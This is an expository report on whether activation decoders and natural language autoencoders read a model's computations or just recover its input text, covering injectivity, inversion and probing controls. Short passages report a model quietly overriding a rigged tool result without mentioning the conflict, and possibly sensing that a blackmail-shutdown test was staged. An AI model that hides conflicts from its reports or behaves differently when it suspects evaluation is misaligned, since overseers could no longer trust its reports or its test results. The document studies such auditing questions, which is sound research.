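# Input reconstruction as a confound for claims that activation decoders read concepts

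## What it means for a decoder to read an activation

An activation decoder is a language model that describes in ordinary words the internal numbers, or activations, of another language model, called the target model. Researchers build decoders because people can't read these numbers directly, and because the numbers can hold information that never appears in the target model's output, such as a guess about the user or a plan for the next line of a poem. But activations also carry much of the text the target model has just processed, so a decoder that recovers this text can give a true and fluent description that reveals nothing about what the target model did with it.

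### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language introduction to one kind of decoder, uses "activations" to mean all the numbers between the input words and the output words. The rest of this report uses "activation" more narrowly, to mean the vector at one layer and one token position.

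At each layer two components add to this vector. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what is there and often retrieves stored facts. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the activation at layer ℓ as a running sum, which in simplified notation is:

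hℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aℓ + mℓ)

Here h₀ is the vector for the input token, and aₖ and mₖ are what attention and the MLP add at layer k. The sum begins with the input, and attention can copy in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a sentence may contain much of the sentence. It may also contain information that isn't in the sentence, such as a fact that an MLP retrieved. Both kinds of content are in the same vector, without labels to distinguish them.

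### How decoders work

The simplest method uses a language model without further training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) runs the target model on a text and saves one activation. It then runs a model, which may be the target model again, on a separate prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's vector at a chosen layer with the saved one, and lets the model continue the prompt. The prompt's wording determines what kind of answer appears. After a pattern of repetitions such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", the model tends to name whatever the vector stands for, while "The capital of X is", with the vector in place of X, elicits a fact about it. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the last word of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

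*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses the same device in a prompt with an instruction to repeat or summarise a message. The activation takes the place of the message, and the model's output can be a sentence or longer.

Unlike these two methods, *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trains the decoder to handle raw activations. It fine-tunes a copy of the target model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using activations paired with questions and answers. In one training example, the target model receives an instruction to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the correct answer mentions self-assured victory. After training, the decoder receives a question and one layer's activations for every token in a passage, and returns an answer.

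*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) widens the range of training tasks. An activation oracle is a decoder meant to answer any question about the activations it receives. Its prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder per activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". Patchscopes overwrites the placeholder's vector, whereas the oracle method scales the activation to the same length as that vector and then adds the two. An oracle can take a single activation or a long sequence of them, and a sequence that covers the whole text offers many more chances to recover that text.

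A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The decoder takes a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces a vector. Training rewards the decoder for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the original activation.

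### Four sources of a correct answer

Suppose the target model processes the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A researcher saves an activation at the last token, gives it to a decoder, asks which state is involved, and gets "Texas". The answer is correct, and it is what we would expect if the target model works in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But the decoder could have gotten "Texas" from several sources.

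One thing a decoder may read from an activation is the input text. For example, it may recover that the sentence mentions Dallas and concerns a state. Researchers call this text inversion. Text inversion alone would yield "Dallas" but not "Texas". If the input had read "Dallas, Texas", it would fully explain both words.

The decoder is itself a language model and surely knows where Dallas is, so it can infer "Texas" from the recovered text even if the target model never represented the state. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using a question about Alice's home country: the decoder may find the country in the activation, or it may find only the name and supply the country itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own method. The layers that run after the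 patch can add information, so a correct output does not guarantee that the patched vector stored all of it. A question adds to the problem by supplying a cue. When asked "which US state?", a decoder that has extracted almost nothing may still reasonably guess "Texas". If such a guess is wrong, it is a confabulation, a fluent claim that the activation does not support.

Chen and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. Given an activation that may have encoded only "Mount Everest", their decoder could produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", with the rest of the sentence following from the first two words. They therefore give each generated word a relevancy score, which is its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it, given the words generated so far in both cases. This score should flag "tourist attraction" as the decoder's addition,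 but it would probably miss "Texas" when the activation supplied only "Dallas". If "Texas" is the first word generated, it gets a high score because the activation has greatly raised its probability, even though the decoder inferred the state from the city.

A decoder may also read computed content, which is what most users want from it. For example, the target model may have retrieved "Texas" on the way to "Austin" and added it to the running sum, where the decoder found it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit", which the model later wrote as the couplet's last word.

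Finally, someone may have planted the content in the activation. Karvonen and colleagues test their oracles on models fine-tuned to play Taboo, where each model hints at a secret word without stating it. If a target model's secret word were "Texas", a decoder reading its activations might output "Texas" on any prompt, including this one. Researchers could get the same result without training by adding a steering vector, a direction in activation space that pushes the model towards some concept, while the model runs. Planted content is artificial, but it is useful in practice because the researcher knows what was added.

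The decoder's output, "Texas", is the same in every case, so it can't show which source the decoder used. Measuring accuracy over a thousand similar sentences would not help either, because a decoder that recovers city names and looks up the states would score as well as one that finds the states in the activations. To separate the sources, an experiment has to make them give different answers, for instance by replacing the target model's intermediate representation of the state while keeping the sentence the same.

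Li and colleagues use the term privileged information for what a decoder ought to deliver, meaning information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. Recovered text fails this test, and the decoder's own knowledge is not information about the target model. Whether computed content such as "Texas" is privileged depends on what we take the decoder to have reported. The fact that Dallas is in Texas is not privileged, since anyone can ask the target model. The fact that the target model had retrieved Texas by this token, in this run, is a better candidate. Asking the model afterwards does not settle whether it had done so, because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a follow-up question lets the model draw inferences from the whole context that it had not drawn at the time. Planted content can also fail the test.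 Anthropic notes in its post on activation oracles that ordinary prompting can extract the secret in one of the secret-keeping tasks.

### Contains, computed, uses

People who report a decoder's output often conflate three claims: that the activation contains X, that the target model computed X, and that the target model uses X. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

Researchers show that an activation contains X by extracting X from it, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe establishes little, because the information may be left over from earlier processing and later layers may not use it. They also distinguish what a representation encodes from what can merely be computed from it, a distinction that matters more for decoders than for probes. If the activation identifies "Dallas",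 a capable language model can derive the state, its governor and its principal exports. The activation "contains" all of these only in a loose sense that makes the claim much less informative. Some researchers prefer simple probes partly because a simple probe has less capacity to work out the answer itself.

To say that the target model computed X is to make a claim about what the model did, and a decoder might output X even if the model never computed it. Anthropic's post gives the example of a model that has noticed various things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself from the clues in the activation. The same could happen with the Dallas sentence. A target model that had memorised a direct link from "state containing Dallas" to "Austin" would answer correctly without retrieving Texas, and the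 decoder might still output "Texas". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less prone to this because its decoder receives one activation and not the full context, but they also warn that the decoder could in principle infer more than the activation encodes. How much this restriction helps depends on how much of the text the activation preserves.

Whether a model uses the information a probe finds is a causal question, so testing it requires an intervention. Amnesic probing finds the direction in activation space that the probe relies on, subtracts the activation's component along it, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the model uses the information, provided the subtraction did not damage something else. Barez and colleagues note that the absence of a change proves little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

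Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened on the couplet by editing the NLA's description so that the rabbit became a mouse. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the target model's activation at the line break. The steering worked roughly half the time, with "mouse" and "house" replacing "rabbit" as the usual rhymes. This result supports the claim of use far better than the description alone.

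In another of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492, and it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and fallen back on it. But the problem is in the text, so a decoder that recovered the problem could have computed the answer itself. The researchers turned to attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, and the precomputed answer contributed more to the reply than the tool's result did. The evidence that the model had computed and used 491 therefore came mostly from the graphs, although the hypothesis came from the NLA.

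### What is at stake for an auditor

An auditor who examines a model before release normally has the prompt, the model's response and any tool results. A decoder that restates this transcript gives the auditor nothing new, which is why Li and colleagues call its output of questionable use for interpretability. Such output can also mislead, because a paraphrase presented as a reading of the model's internals looks like independent confirmation of what the auditor already thought.

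One of Anthropic's safety tests shows why the source of a decoder's description matters. The target model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and the test is whether it resorts to blackmail. In one transcript Claude Opus 4.6 declined to, and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion of a test. The NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the target model had formed that suspicion, its good conduct is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation. But if the decoder recovered the plot and itself produced the judgement that it was contrived, the finding is about the script, which the auditor could have read directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot observe what the model believed. They tested the measurement indirectly by making scenarios more realistic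 or steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measurement generally changed as expected.

Auditors do not always need all three claims. A filter that flags dangerous inputs only needs to detect a property, and for that purpose Barez and colleagues accept evidence that the activation contains it. A decoder can also be useful as a source of leads. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the switch. The researchers therefore checked the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. The data confirmed the lead regardless of what information the decoder had used. Whether decoders supply such leads more often than a careful reading of the transcript does is a separate question. Barez and colleagues cite one comparison in which tools that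 read activations, including oracles, gave AI agents no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting how a model would behave under changed conditions.

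## How much of the input text an activation keeps

A decoder can recover the input text only if the activation has preserved it. In theory, different prompts almost never end in the same activation, and searches through billions of pairs of prompts, in models running at their normal precision, have found none that do. This holds even though an activation has the same size for a prompt of three words as for one of three thousand, attention averages over many positions, and normalisation discards the overall scale of a vector.

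### Why different prompts give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of the model's initial weights. "Decoder-only" describes models such as GPT and Llama, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and is unrelated to activation decoders.

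The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the weights θ as the variable. If r(s; θ) is the last-token activation for prompt s, the squared distance between the two activations is

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when d(θ) = 0, so the task is to show that very few weight settings make this distance zero.

The function d is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials, softmax, the usual form of normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU are all real-analytic, and adding, multiplying or composing them gives another real-analytic function. A transformer is a finite composition of such functions. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. In a model with two weights, for example, d could be zero along a few curves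 in the plane, but not over a whole patch unless it were zero everywhere.

To rule out that two prompts give the same activation at every weight setting, we need only one setting that separates them. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, we can switch off the rest of the network, so that the activation is just the last token's embedding plus a position vector, and choose these vectors so that the two activations differ. If the prompts differ only at earlier tokens, we can set one attention head to copy the first mismatched token into the last position. The colliding weights therefore have zero volume, and random initial weights from a continuous distribution have probability zero of being among them. Because the vocabulary and context length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

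The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent is also an analytic map, from old weights to new ones, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it cannot flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none. To get a collision, someone has to build it deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding.

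To test the theory on real models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about five billion in all. They counted two activations as colliding if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions. Both tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they support the theorem but prove nothing about untested prompts.

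### Getting the text back

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt. Their example uses a vocabulary of three letters, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt "a b". The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on a, b and c in turn and compares each result with the observed activation. Only a matches, so it then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" against the activation at the second position, where only "a b" matches. This takes at most six trials. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes at most T × V trials, whereas guessing whole prompts could take V to the power T. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and on GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each.

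SIPIT needs the activations at every position. With only the last one, it could not confirm the first token before moving on to the second. Nikolaou and colleagues state that a single last-token activation is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. An activation oracle that receives the whole sequence has the same activations SIPIT uses, while a natural language autoencoder receives only one vector. SIPIT also runs the target model repeatedly to test its guesses, which no decoder does. Its perfect score therefore shows that the activations contain the input text, but not how much of that text a decoder extracts.

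Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, get similar results by searching through continuous vectors instead of tokens. At each position they start from an arbitrary vector, adjust it by gradient descent until the model produces the observed activation, and then look for the nearest real token. On ten-token prompts and the last layer of GPT-2 small, this recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they allowed more steps and tested more candidate tokens. On a shared set of prompts, SIPIT was faster and more accurate, taking 0.65 seconds per token with 100% accuracy.

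Most of the errors were on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens are close together, so a slight error in the search selects the wrong one. The search recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly, and those are the words that make a decoder's description sound specific. Decoders may not show the same pattern, because they often recover the gist of a text more readily than its particular facts.

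Other researchers train a model to invert the activations. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of GPT-2 prefixes exactly from full sequences of activations. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from the internal states of large language models.

Bell's main experiment suggests that it is hard to blur the input text out of an activation while leaving the rest intact. Bell added random noise to activations from a single layer in 1,536 different patterns, then measured how much the noise damaged the model's predictions and how often an attacker who knew the pattern could pick the right prompt from a list of candidates. No pattern gave even moderate protection while doing only moderate damage to the predictions. The experiment covers only Gaussian noise, so it doesn't rule out other ways of removing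 the text.

### What rounding changes

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but actual transformers use a finite number of bits, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* By simple counting, injectivity must then fail somewhere. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2 to the power 65,536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts outnumber those values once prompts reach roughly 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a last-token activation. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, however, so we can infer little from this count about the text people actually write.

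von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, works out how much rounding a set of activations can bear. If the closest two are a distance m apart, then moving each by less than m/2 cannot make any of them coincide. Rounding every coordinate to a multiple of δ moves a vector with n coordinates by at most √n × δ/2, so collisions are impossible as long as δ is below m/√n. In tests on up to 100,000 texts with Llama and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at the usual 16-bit precision, and none after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The same paper notes that the formal argument does not strictly cover ReLU, a common activation function with a kink in it, or training that clips gradients or updates the weights at low precision.

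Rounding can also matter without causing a collision. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that when TinyLlama-1.1B is run in two common 16-bit formats, its activations differ by 0.002 at the bottom of the network and by 0.92 at the top. The closest pair of prompts in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.620 apart. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that an inverter working in the wrong number format could confuse very similar prompts, though it would rarely confuse a prompt about Dallas with one about Denver.

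For the short and medium-length prompts in most decoder experiments, then, it is reasonable to assume that a last-token activation identifies the text. This does not guarantee that a decoder can read the text from it. Assigning every possible sentence its own arbitrary serial number is also injective, but nobody could learn anything about a sentence from its number without the list of assignments.

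### Why "the activation contains it" establishes so little

Let X be the input text, H the activation and Y any property one might ask a decoder about. For a fixed model that runs without randomness, H = f(X). The mutual information I(Y;H) is the average number of bits by which learning H reduces uncertainty about Y, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A vertical bar means "given", so I(Y;H|X) is what H adds for someone who already has X. We can divide the information that X and H jointly carry about Y in two ways, and both must give the same total:

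I(Y;X) + I(Y;H|X) = I(Y;H) + I(Y;X|H)

Because X fixes H, the activation adds nothing once we have the text, and I(Y;H|X) = 0. Rearranging gives

I(Y;H) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;X|H) ≤ I(Y;X)

If f is injective, H also determines X, so the subtracted term is zero and the two sides are equal. The activation then carries exactly as much information about Y as the text does, for any Y.

The activation therefore contains full information about every property of the text, including properties that the target model never worked out. If the prompt contains an arithmetic problem, the activation contains all the information needed to work out the answer, even if the model can't do arithmetic. When a decoder gets such questions right, we learn nothing about the target model beyond what the theorem already guarantees.

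The equation I(Y;H|X) = 0 also implies that a fixed model has no privileged information, even about its own run. For example, let Y be whether the target model, given the Dallas prompt, had retrieved "Texas" by layer 20. In a fixed model, Y depends only on the text, because anyone with the weights and enough time could rerun the model and look. Li and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it refers to what one can get by prompting, a limit on access that mutual information does not account for.

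Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about BERT, an earlier language model that researchers were then probing for grammar. They assumed without proof that every representation was unique, which they considered mild. They concluded that BERT's representations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so we would learn only about language, not about BERT, from a perfect probe.

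### Where the argument stops applying

The derivation assumes that only the text varies. Suppose a researcher trains two copies of a target model, one with the secret word "Texas" and one with "Ohio", picks one by tossing a coin, and runs it on a neutral prompt. Then H = f(X, W), where W is the weights. The prompt contains no information about the secret word Y, but the activation may reveal it completely, so I(Y;H|X) can be as high as one bit. A steering vector, or anything else that affects the activation without passing through the text, can also add information that the text lacks. The activation's advantage over the text shrinks if the text includes earlier replies from the model that contain hints about the word, because those replies also depend on W.

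A positive result can also arise because the baseline is given only part of the text, B. If H identifies the whole of X, then I(Y;H|B) = I(Y;X|B), which is the information about Y that the missing text adds. For example, a baseline might be given only the user's last message, while the decoder's activation also reflects a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions that come before the conversation). The decoder will beat the baseline on any question about those instructions, and text inversion alone is enough to explain the difference.

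Pimentel and colleagues measured such a gap by comparing BERT's representations, which reflect the whole sentence, with fastText vectors, which reflect only the word. For labelling grammatical relations, BERT gave at most 12% more information, in English. For parts of speech, it gave more information in only five of eleven languages and less in several others, which is impossible in theory because the sentence includes the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to probes that had too little data to extract all the information. Mutual information measures what an ideal probe or decoder could extract, and every real one extracts less.

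### Two activations with the same information

Suppose a and b are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and the target is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One activation stores only a and b, and another also stores a XOR b. Both carry exactly one bit of information about the target, because either one determines it and the target is itself a fair coin toss. Mutual information places no limits on the reader, so it is the same whether or not the model has computed the XOR.

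Now restrict the reader to a linear threshold classifier, which multiplies each stored number by a weight, adds a constant, and answers 1 if the total is above zero. On the first activation, a total of a + b − 0.5 gives these answers:

| a | b | a XOR b | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

No other choice of weights does better than three out of four. With weights u and v and constant c, a perfect score would require u + c and v + c to be above zero, and c and u + v + c to be zero or below. These conditions contradict each other, because adding the first two makes u + v + 2c positive and adding the last two makes it zero or negative. On the second activation, the classifier can get all four right by giving weight only to the stored XOR. A flexible decoder gets all four right on both activations, because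 it can compute the XOR from a and b.

One activation might represent Dallas and the relation "state containing", while another also represents Texas. A linear probe might be able to tell them apart, but a language model decoder that can itself infer Texas from Dallas and the relation will answer "Texas" for both.

But limiting the reader also has a problem. Passing a and b through a layer of random nonlinear units will usually make their XOR linearly readable, even though nobody trained the layer to compute it. A linear probe's success on the second activation is therefore evidence only that some processing happened.

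### Control tasks and usable information

These ideas come from a debate about probes that predates activation decoders. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that if a representation loses no information about its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They asked how to tell whether a successful probe had found grammar in the representation or had itself learned the grammar. To test this, they built a control task for part-of-speech tagging by giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. The representation could not contain these tags, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

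A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags, and its score on the random tags shows how much it could have achieved by memorising.

Pimentel and colleagues replied to this paper that anyone measuring information should always use the best probe available, because a weaker one only gives a worse estimate. They considered the choice between "encodes the structure" and "learned the task" a false dichotomy, and they saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They conceded that researchers who prefer simple probes may instead be interested in how easily a later part of the network could extract the property, and they called for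 a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrowed the disagreement by showing that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, and randomising the representations are equivalent forms of control.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching each activation into another run will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

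Testing with random labels works poorly for decoders that are themselves language models. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as a probe and found that it reached 74.48% on a random-tag task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A more basic problem is that random labels expose what a probe memorised during its own training, whereas a decoder already has knowledge from pretraining. A decoder that recovers "Dallas" and supplies "Texas" from its own weights would do well on real states and badly on labels randomly assigned to cities, so its selectivity would be high even though it inferred the state itself.

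Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition that takes the reader's limits into account. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's theory the message carries full information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but in practice it is useless until someone decrypts it. They fix a family 𝒱 of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. Let L(Y|Z) be the lowest average surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer, that any predictor in 𝒱 can achieve on Y when it sees Z, and let L(Y) be the same quantity when it sees nothing. The usable information is

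I𝒱(Z → Y) = L(Y) − L(Y|Z)

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can create usable information, as decryption does. In the XOR example, let 𝒱 be the linear classifiers that output probabilities. Given the pair (a, b), none of them can do better than answering 50% every time, because the penalty for being confidently wrong on the fourth case cancels the gain on the other three. The first activation therefore has zero bits of usable information about the XOR, and the second has one.

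What remained was to subtract what a baseline already provides. The usual method trained one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, and compared their scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show how this can mislead. Imagine a representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so the representation scores below a baseline that knows only the word, although it holds exactly what the baseline lacks. Their remedy is to give the baseline B to both probes, and the representation H to only one of them:

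I𝒱(H → Y | B) = L(Y|B) − L(Y|B, H)

Part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. With the change, Hewitt and colleagues found that the part already explained by word identity faded, while the part that depends on context lasted much deeper into the network.

For a decoder, the natural choice of B is the whole input text. Shannon's version of the quantity is then zero for any fixed model, but the usable version can be positive, because the target model may have computed something that the reader cannot compute from the text. In the XOR example, a linear reader that already has a and b gains one bit from the second activation and nothing from the first, while a flexible reader gains nothing from either. The result therefore depends on both the reader and the activation, and a comparison is fair only if the reader without the activation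 is as capable as the reader with it. The activation also adds less for a stronger decoder on any question that can be answered from the text. Many decoders are fine-tuned copies of the target model, so they can already work out much of what the target can.

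## How training teaches decoders to restate the input

Training pushes a decoder to extract whatever raises its score. Researchers seldom know what the target model computed from its input text, so they take most of their training answers from the text itself. A decoder that recovers the text can therefore score well in training without learning to read anything else.

### The training mixture for activation oracles

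Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles on about one million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby tokens | 600,000 | The text just before or just after the activations |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | A label that an existing dataset gives the text |
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | An answer that a language model wrote about the prompt |

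For nearby-token prediction, the researchers take one activation, or a run of neighbouring ones, from a web page or chat log. They train the oracle to write the 1 to 20 tokens before or after it (an appendix gives the upper limit as 50). Suppose the text is "The mayor of Dallas opened the new bridge on Tuesday", the activation comes from "bridge", and each word is one token. If the prompt asks for the previous five tokens, the correct answer is "of Dallas opened the new". Unless it guesses, the oracle can only get this right by recovering the input text from the activation, which is text inversion.

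If the prompt asks for the next two tokens, the correct answer is "on Tuesday", which the target model had not yet read at "bridge". The oracle could read the target model's own prediction from the activation, which would be computed content. It could also recover "The mayor of Dallas opened the new bridge" and continue the sentence itself. Since the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, it should continue the sentence about as well as the target would, so we can't tell the two methods apart from the training score. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 learned only to predict earlier tokens, so its whole task was inversion.

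Karvonen and colleagues never let the tokens that supply the activations overlap with the tokens the oracle must write, because they want the oracle to use information encoded in the activations instead of simply reconstructing the tokens it was given. This rule stops the oracle from earning credit for naming "bridge" from the activation at "bridge", which would be easy because the running sum starts with that token's own vector. But it does not prevent text inversion, because "Dallas" is also part of the input and attention has carried it forward to "bridge". If anything, the rule trains the oracle to recover text beyond the few tokens whose activations it receives.

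The classification examples come from seven datasets, covering properties such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. An oracle that recovers "a dull and overlong film" can classify the sentiment from those words, and one that recovers a factual statement can assess its truth using facts learned in training. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle can solve many of these tasks by text inversion when given the full sequence. They therefore supply only a single activation in two-thirds of the classification examples, taken 1 to 5 tokens before the end of the text, which makes inversion harder but does not rule it out.

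The questions about system prompts come from Pan and colleagues, who put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before a conversation and had a GPT model write questions and answers about it. The oracle receives activations from the instruction, from the user's message after it, or from the message and the reply together. When the activations come from the instruction, the oracle only has to recover it. When they come from the user's message alone, the oracle has to find what attention carried forward from the instruction, so it can't answer by naming the words at those positions. Of the tasks, this is the closest to what an auditor wants, because the instruction affects how the target model behaves. But the instruction is still part of the input, and when the activations also cover the reply, the pirate talk appears in the reply's text.

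A decoder can do well on questions like these by recovering the input text. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a decoder to reconstruct the input, then had a separate model use the reconstruction to answer questions about the text's gist and details. With no other training, this method beat activation oracles when the target model was Llama-3.1-8B but fell slightly short of them with Mistral-Small-24B. It beat them on both after further training that rewarded the decoder for reconstructions that let a model answer such questions correctly.

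Throughout this training, the activations come from the unmodified target model, so a given text always produces the same activations. The text and the target model's internal state never imply different correct answers in a training example. An oracle that recovered the text well from the activations and reasoned as well as the target model would rarely score worse than one that read the target model's computations.

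Training an oracle to predict nearby tokens can still teach it to read more than text. Karvonen and colleagues compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples, one with only classification and system-prompt questions and the other with 60% nearby-token prediction. Oracles trained on the second did better on most evaluations. Enlarging the mixture also made the Qwen3-8B oracle substantially better at finding secret words and invented biographical facts, which exist only in a fine-tuned model's weights. Practice at recovering text may therefore improve how well an oracle reads activations generally. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* concludes, however, that because most of the training in this mixture involves tokens near the activation, oracles can answer by paraphrasing nearby text, which explains many of their apparent successes. Both conclusions may be right,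 since an oracle could learn to read other content and still paraphrase whenever the text supplies an answer.

### When the oracle copies instead of answering

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on a task they call PastLens, in which the model receives one activation and reproduces the preceding 1 to 50 tokens. The number of training sequences varied across copies, from 16,000 to 3 million. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy on Pan and colleagues' question-answering data and tested it on several evaluations.

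On the CoT Hints evaluation, the models trained on two million and three million sequences ignored the question and tried to write out the preceding tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the question-answering stage had failed to override what the models learned from PastLens. They report this failure only for the two longest runs and only on this evaluation. The failure was easy to notice, but the output would have looked like a success if the question-answering stage had taught the models to phrase recovered text as an answer.

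On the other evaluations, PastLens models often matched models that started from a trained NLA. We can't tell from this whether PastLens taught them to read anything besides text. The evaluations were adapted from another set, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on that set.

### Learning from summaries

NLAs also start from the text, though they don't train on nearby tokens or on questions. A language model that hasn't been trained on raw activations in place of words produces nonsense when given one, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with ordinary fine-tuning. They cut documents off at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe the text up to that point. The decoder learns to write Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the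 activation from the description.

The prompt asks Claude for the four or five features of the text that would be most important to a language model for predicting what comes next, and for what the model must be "thinking about" where the text is cut off, rather than for a plain summary. Claude may quote the text and is given 150 to 200 words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" because they want the decoder to start close to its eventual task.

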